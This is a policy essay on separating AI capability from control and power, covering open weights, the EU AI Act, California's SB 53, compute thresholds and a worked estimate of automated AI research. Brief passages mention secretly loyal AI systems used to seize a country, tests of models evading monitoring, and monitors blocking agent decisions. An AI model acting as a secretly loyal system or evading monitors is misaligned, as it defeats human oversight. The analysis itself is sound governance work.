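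Sienicki and Sienicki argue that greater capability does not by itself make an AI system more dangerous, because its effects also depend on what people allow it to do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. Capability therefore differs from power. A highly capable hacking system has very little power without a network connection, while a mediocre system has a lot if it can switch off a city's electricity. An owner can change a system's power in an afternoon by changing its permissions, and retesting the model would not detect the difference.

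Reliability raises the same problem. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, argues that reliability and safety are related but different. A system that follows a thief's orders without a mistake is reliable but not safe.

Control also affects how capability is measured. The United Nations panel found that companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a developer can be better off not knowing what its model can do. If it finds that the model gives dangerous answers, it can train the model to refuse. But if it builds the best hacking tool it can around the model and the tool works, it may have no fix, and would have to release the model knowing what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore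 want outsiders to lead such tests. Outsiders still depend on the developer for access, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed, so readers need to know who controlled the evidence to judge how complete it is.

### When a remedy for one problem worsens the other

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. The UN panel rates outsiders' control over a closed model as "none" and over an open-weight model as "medium". It gives closed models the highest rating for the developer's ability to limit misuse, though it considers even this currently insufficient, and rates open-weight models "almost none". A regulator will therefore favour publishing the weights if it considers only dependence, and oppose it if it considers only misuse.

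Controls built into chips involve a similar trade-off. They could help enforce safety rules, but if one manufacturer or country owns them, everyone else will depend on that owner even more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends open standards, so that the same method of verifying compliance works on chips from different makers. This would spread the power to check compliance but wouldn't create any new chipmakers.

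The effect of breaking up a leading developer is harder to predict. Vipra and Korinek note that a few firms earning monopoly profits can build more powerful models sooner than many firms earning thin profits, and can negotiate better terms with chip suppliers and skilled workers. If more powerful models bring more risk, breaking up the leaders could slow development and make it safer. But having more competitors also increases the pressure to skip tests, so a breakup could have the opposite effect. A competition authority that looked only at prices would have no reason to consider either possibility.

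Supporters of separation can reasonably reply that these conflicts arise when somebody chooses a remedy, not when evaluators test a model or economists study a market. The conflicts are a reason to consider control and capability together when choosing remedies, but the two can still be measured separately.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from corporate power?

Some critics want to keep catastrophic risk out of the analysis because, they argue, talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from the harm AI does now, which suits the companies responsible. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote, in a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that people should "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who start an assessment with catastrophic capabilities may neglect corporate power even if they try to be fair.

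*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from present harm. One version holds that this happens because such talk increases hype and investment in AI. Its supporters have to show that hype and investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the rise drew attention away from present harm. The second claim looks doubtful. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

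*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people, on whether talk of existential risk makes people care less about present harm. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

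The table shows how far the headlines about extinction moved people's ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would support the distraction claim.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
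| Their likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But only one of the six results for immediate harms is negative.

That result, −0.42 in Study 2, should be read with caution because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. In Study 3, they put the same question to more people and found a small rise. The reported p-value implies a 95% range of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of more than a fifth of a point looks unlikely. The only result in the table that stayed clearly significant after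 the correction was the +0.18 in Study 1, which is in the opposite direction to a distraction effect.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about immediate harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. The harms they mention include bias, misinformation and job losses but not concentrated corporate power, so the experiments don't directly test whether alarming headlines make people care less about that.

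A survey participant can also rate every risk highly without giving anything up, but a regulator with ten inspectors who moves four of them to catastrophic risks has six left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction seems most plausible in those areas, but nobody has tested it there nearly as well as in survey experiments.

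Recent actions by official bodies give some support to each side. The *International AI Safety Report* lost its section on market concentration when its focus shifted to frontier risks, as the critics would expect. But the UN panel took up the subject within months, and in the same summer the European Commission issued its orders on WhatsApp and Android. Some research on catastrophe is also about corporate power. Davidson and colleagues drew attention to what a few executives control when they warned that the head of an AI company could use secretly loyal systems to seize a country.

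### How seldom the research communities work together

Joint analysis needs people who can work across fields, and they may be scarce. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They associate safety with loss of control and existential risk, and ethics with bias, fairness and accountability. About 45% of the selected papers were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics, and only 9.5% used keywords from both fields.

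Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about half if they had chosen partners without regard to field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% for ethics researchers'. Both are below the overall percentage because a collaboration between the fields counts in both groups' figures but only once in the total.

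The division between individual researchers is less clear. By Roytburg and Miller's labels, 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, and these authors might connect the fields. The three percentages fit together exactly if every author counted is on one side or the other, which suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence arises because a few people are very well connected in scientific collaboration generally, and only a little comes from the divide. There is firmer evidence of a gap in the share of safety–ethics pairs connected by chains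 of up to five links, which is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture what researchers learn from people they never write with. Their two groups also don't correspond neatly to capability evaluators and political economists. Many ethics researchers study biased data or unfair decisions, and competition economists seldom publish at computer science conferences. The distance between someone who builds hacking tests and someone who studies cloud contracts may be greater than any in this study, but nobody seems to have measured it.

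Someone who favours separate analysis could regard all this as ordinary specialisation. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to assess control and capability together, because few people will be trusted by both fields. Roytburg and Miller suggest conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.

### Measuring separately, judging jointly

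The compromise is to measure capability and control separately, then consider the findings together. Evaluators establish what a model can do, and a second team establishes who controls it and who depends on those controllers. Both teams publish their findings, and one group reviews them all before anyone recommends a remedy. The capability test remains repeatable, and readers can see which finding led to the decision.

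Control and capability can't be analysed entirely separately, because a model's score on each test depends on the token budget the evaluators choose. The right budget depends on who might misuse the model and how much compute they could get, so the team analysing control has to give the evaluators that information before testing starts. The evaluators should also state who gave them access and what they couldn't see.

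Supporters of a fully joint analysis can still object that the judges become involved too late. If neither team has looked into a question, such as whether the evaluators depend on the developer for free tokens, the judges have no findings on it to weigh. The compromise is also slower, since a third group has to meet after the other two have finished. The delay matters little for a merger that takes a year to review, but in an emergency, such as a dangerous flaw becoming public overnight, a government may have to act on the capability finding alone and study control afterwards.

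### A case with opposite verdicts

Dogwood, an invented company, sells a model that finds and repairs security flaws in the networks of water utilities. With its safeguards off, the model can break into 70 of 100 test networks. All 40 water utilities in one country rely on it and have dismissed the staff who used to do this work. Dogwood can end the service with 30 days' notice. The government is considering whether to make the company publish the model's weights.

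The capability finding counts against publication, because anyone with enough chips could then attack a water supply, but the control finding counts in favour, because Dogwood would lose its power over the utilities.

If the two analyses are fully separate, the security agency advises the government to keep the weights closed, and the competition authority advises it to publish them. Each is right about the problem it studied. Neither has much reason to look for another solution, because the security agency never considered the 30 days' notice and the competition authority never considered the 70 networks.

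A joint team would probably notice a third option, which is to give copies of the model to two vetted companies that could take over the service. But if the team published only an overall rating, such as "moderate concern", nobody could tell how the rating should change if Dogwood retrained the model and its score fell to 5. Dogwood could also dismiss the score of 70 as the work of people who wanted to end its monopoly. A joint team could avoid both problems by publishing its separate findings, but it would then be doing most of what the compromise proposes.

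Under the compromise, the judges can also find the third option and say what would change their minds. If the model could break into only five networks, publishing the weights might be the simplest solution. If the utilities had five suppliers to choose from, Dogwood could keep its weights and nobody would need a backup.

Even then, the judges can't decide from the findings alone. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that Dogwood withdraws, and each company that holds the weights has a 1% chance of having them stolen. Giving copies to two more companies would protect the utilities if Dogwood left, but would raise the yearly chance of theft from 1% to about 3%. The copies are worth having unless a theft would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as a withdrawal. If the judges think it would, the government should leave the weights with Dogwood, demand much longer notice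 of withdrawal and pay the utilities to rehire some of their staff.

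## How can one assessment combine the two?

A regulator has to use the criteria in its own law, whereas the judges in Dogwood's case could weigh any findings they liked. Laws in the European Union and California already combine signs of a model's capability with signs of a company's size or reach.

### The European Union's criteria

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can qualify if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The criteria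 for the Commission's decision, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include test results, access to tools and the number of registered end-users. The Commission must also presume a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Wide use brings dangers of its own. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, give the example of a politically biased chatbot. It would have little effect on public debate if only a few people used it, but it might have more if millions did, even if the model is far from the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think such harm is almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

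It is unclear whether reach alone is enough to establish systemic risk in law. An explanatory passage in the Act allows for such risk from either capabilities or reach, but the Act's definition ties it to high-impact capabilities. The number of users is also a poor measure of dependence. Dogwood's 40 water utilities would count as 40 business users, far below the threshold of 10,000, although a whole country gets its water from them. Röttger and colleagues deliberately left use in critical services out of their measure.

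Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Under the Code, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is only one of the examples they consider when looking for further risks. But the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the ability to automate AI research, access to computing power and the number of users. Evaluators must also draw out at least as much of a model's capability as the relevant attackers could, so they need to know who those attackers might be and what resources they might have.

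Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to both.

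The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of some of the most advanced models reportedly received questions about security and outside testing. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems will apply no earlier than December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

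### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner.

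| Main duties | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | no | yes |

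Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has only the first two duties. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys the start-up, all five duties apply, although the model is the same. If the start-up instead raises $5 billion from investors who don't control it, it still counts as small, because size under the law depends on revenue, not on money available to spend.

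California's transparency law for large AI models took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. Three states had passed laws of this kind by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules.

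### Why training compute is a poor stand-in

Regulators chose training compute for practical reasons. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

The correlation has since weakened. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on compute assumed that progress would keep coming from larger pretraining runs. In 2024, OpenAI released o1 alongside o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also used less than that, so SB 53's definition of a frontier model excludes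 them.

Other measures of training can also rank models wrongly. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the reply of Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have applied to the weaker model first. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the company.

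Even the count of operations depends on which work is included. If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on experiments it abandons and another 6 × 10^25 on the final model, the total exceeds California's threshold only if the abandoned work counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025 paper) argues that it should, because developers could otherwise hide much of their work from regulators.

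Training compute is a worse measure of power, because it describes what a company has already done. A developer that trained a model with 10^26 operations and then lost its chips would still be over the threshold. At the end of 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave owned enough chips to finish such a training run in three and a half days if no tenant were using them, but it would not be over the threshold unless it trained a model itself.

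These are good reasons not to treat the threshold as a final judgement on a model, but it can still help regulators decide which models to examine first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission, recommends using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The threshold would have to rise as training runs grow, and regulators would need another way to find small but dangerous models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a US government body to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date.

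### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the whole company that develops frontier AI. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Ball wrote the proposal before joining the White House science office.

One argument for regulating the whole company compares AI developers to banks. It makes sense to approve drugs individually because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the bank itself because something it does can make its products dangerous overnight. Similarly, a developer might let a foreign government steal a method for training powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety checks. Neither danger is a property of a particular model. Rules for the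 whole company also avoid arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one.

A developer could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat such companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, an attempt would be obvious. They worry more that if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, rules for the largest developers will not cover many of the people who have such models. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

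High spending is also only a rough sign of control, because it doesn't show who owns the developer's chips or who depends on its products. A fixed spending threshold of $1 billion will cover more companies as budgets grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan still expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

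They also suggest a hybrid, in which training one large model would bring the whole company under the rules. SB 53 works partly like this, since its duties extend to a developer's internal use and governance. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare goes further and would make every frontier developer follow the rules of an industry body overseen by a government supervisor. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body. The proposal relies on the body's design and its supervisor to prevent this.

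### A procedure in six steps

Regulators can use thresholds to decide whom to look at, but someone still has to judge the danger. An assessor can combine capability and control without giving them a joint score by taking these steps in order.

1. Name the harm precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened.
2. Find the capability it needs, and check the best test results.
3. Find the compute and access it needs, including access to the model's weights.
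4. List who has both the capability and the compute.
5. Ask who could stop each of them, and how fast.
6. Change each answer in turn, and note which verdicts change.

Evaluators can do the second step, and political economists can do the fourth and fifth. They need to work together on the third because a model's abilities depend partly on its compute.

### Three actors and automated AI research

An assessment could define the harm as one organisation making two years' worth of AI progress in six months, before anyone outside can check its systems. A year of progress means what Anthropic achieved in a year at its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The two-year threshold is arbitrary, but any threshold lets analysts compare cases.

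The capability needed is AI that makes research four times as fast. METR estimated that AI had made research at Anthropic only about twice as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and helped with over 90%. So AI probably doesn't have the needed capability yet, but forecasts have been too low before. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

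The first actor, Google, owns its chips and builds models. At the end of 2025, its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. The second, Anthropic, used about 1.19 million and rented nearly all of them. The third, a hypothetical actor, has 10,000 H100s and an open-weight model.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Google DeepMind and Anthropic use half their compute for research, leaving them 790,000 and 595,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports a roughly even split at OpenAI in 2025. The open-weight holder has no customers and uses everything for research.
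- All three have equally good models. This is generous to the open-weight holder, since open models are some months behind.
- With today's models, research at Anthropic's scale goes twice as fast as in 2024–25. With a stronger model, it goes four times as fast.
- An organisation with a fraction x of Anthropic's research compute works at between x and x^0.45 of its speed. The first figure applies if its AI workforce is smaller or larger in proportion, and the second if only its compute for experiments differs. The exponent comes from Tadepalli's rough model of Anthropic's progress.
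- In the cancelled-contract case, a supplier gives notice on the first day and takes back 470,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents after 90 days. That is as many as Amazon's Indiana campus held. The 90 days come from the SpaceX contract, not from Amazon's.

The table shows how many months of progress each would make in six months.

| Case | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Open-weight holder |
|---|---|---|---|
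| Today's models | 14–16 | 12 | 0.2–1.9 |
| Today's models, contract cancelled | 14–16 | 10–11 | 0.2–1.9 |
| Stronger model | 27–32 | 24 | 0.4–3.8 |
| Stronger model, contract cancelled | 27–32 | 19–22 | 0.4–3.8 |

With today's models, nobody reaches 24 months. With a stronger model, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both do, though Anthropic reaches exactly 24 months only because of how the assumptions define a stronger model. Cancelling the contract then puts Anthropic back below 24 months. The open-weight holder stays below 24 months in every case, and would need about 60 times as many chips to match Anthropic.

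Epoch AI's ranges for Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's compute overlap, so Anthropic may have had more than Google DeepMind. Both have probably added a great deal since then.

The 90 days' notice leaves Anthropic's compute untouched for half of the six months, which makes the contract less important. Anthropic could also keep all its research going by cutting the compute that serves customers from 595,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents, if it could bear the loss of revenue.

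The supplier's identity can also change the verdict. Google rents chips to Anthropic. If Google took back the 470,000 chips and gave them to DeepMind's researchers, DeepMind would make 30 to 41 months of progress with the stronger model. An analyst who looked only at Anthropic would conclude that the cancellation made the world safer, even though it widened the leader's advantage.

### Who could stop them?

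Google owns its chips, so no outside owner can take them back. Chipmakers could refuse new deliveries, but the installed chips would keep running. The US government ended public access to Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, but it is less clear what power it could use to halt research inside a company. The European Commission could restrict sales of a model in Europe, but the developer could still use it in its own laboratory. Under SB 53, California would normally receive a summary of internal risks every three months, so officials might see only two during the six months. The law provides for reports and penalties but gives the state no power to stop the research.

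Developers can also stop their own AI agents. Infobae reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time, and that its automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. Such monitors may catch a misbehaving agent, but they don't protect against misuse by the company's leaders.

Nobody can withdraw the open-weight holder's model. If the holder rents chips, the company that owns them could switch them off, but if the holder owns the chips, the authorities would have to find them first. At the efficiency of the Stargate Abilene data centre, 10,000 H100s would need only about 12 megawatts. The holder would also probably fall below the legal thresholds. A training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly ten months on these chips, and renting them at an illustrative $3 an hour each would cost about $260 million a year, well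 below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold.

This holder could be the most worrying of the three for a different harm, hacking. Renting 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each costs $30,000 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated network cost about $11 an hour each, so the same money would pay for roughly 2,700 at once. If an open-weight model became equally good at hacking, the holder could run attacks on that scale, and no developer could monitor the use or suspend the account.

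### Common errors

A common error is to count all the chips a company owns as chips its laboratory uses. At the end of 2025 Google owned 4.2 times as much compute as Anthropic used, but Google DeepMind used only about 1.3 times as much as Anthropic. Adding the chips Google owns to those Anthropic uses would also count some of them twice, because Anthropic rents from Google. Another mistake is to assume that a laboratory rents all of its cloud suppliers' capacity, which Epoch AI warns against in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic.

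Another is to add scores that measure different things, as in the earlier average for the hacking system and the payroll program. Points for training compute and points for users should stay separate for the same reason. Röttger and colleagues also write that risks from wide use and risks from capability need different methods to detect and reduce them. Tests for political bias would help with a widely used chatbot, while a model with dangerous capabilities needs hacking tests and better protection of its weights.

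Analysts also sometimes mistake control that a company could use for control it is using. Amazon could severely disrupt Anthropic's work by withholding chips, but that is no evidence that Amazon chooses Anthropic's research projects. Analysts should be equally careful about counting a supplier's power as a safeguard. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it would lose a lot of money by stopping a dangerous project there. Analysts who list Amazon among those who could stop Anthropic should also ask what would persuade it to do so.
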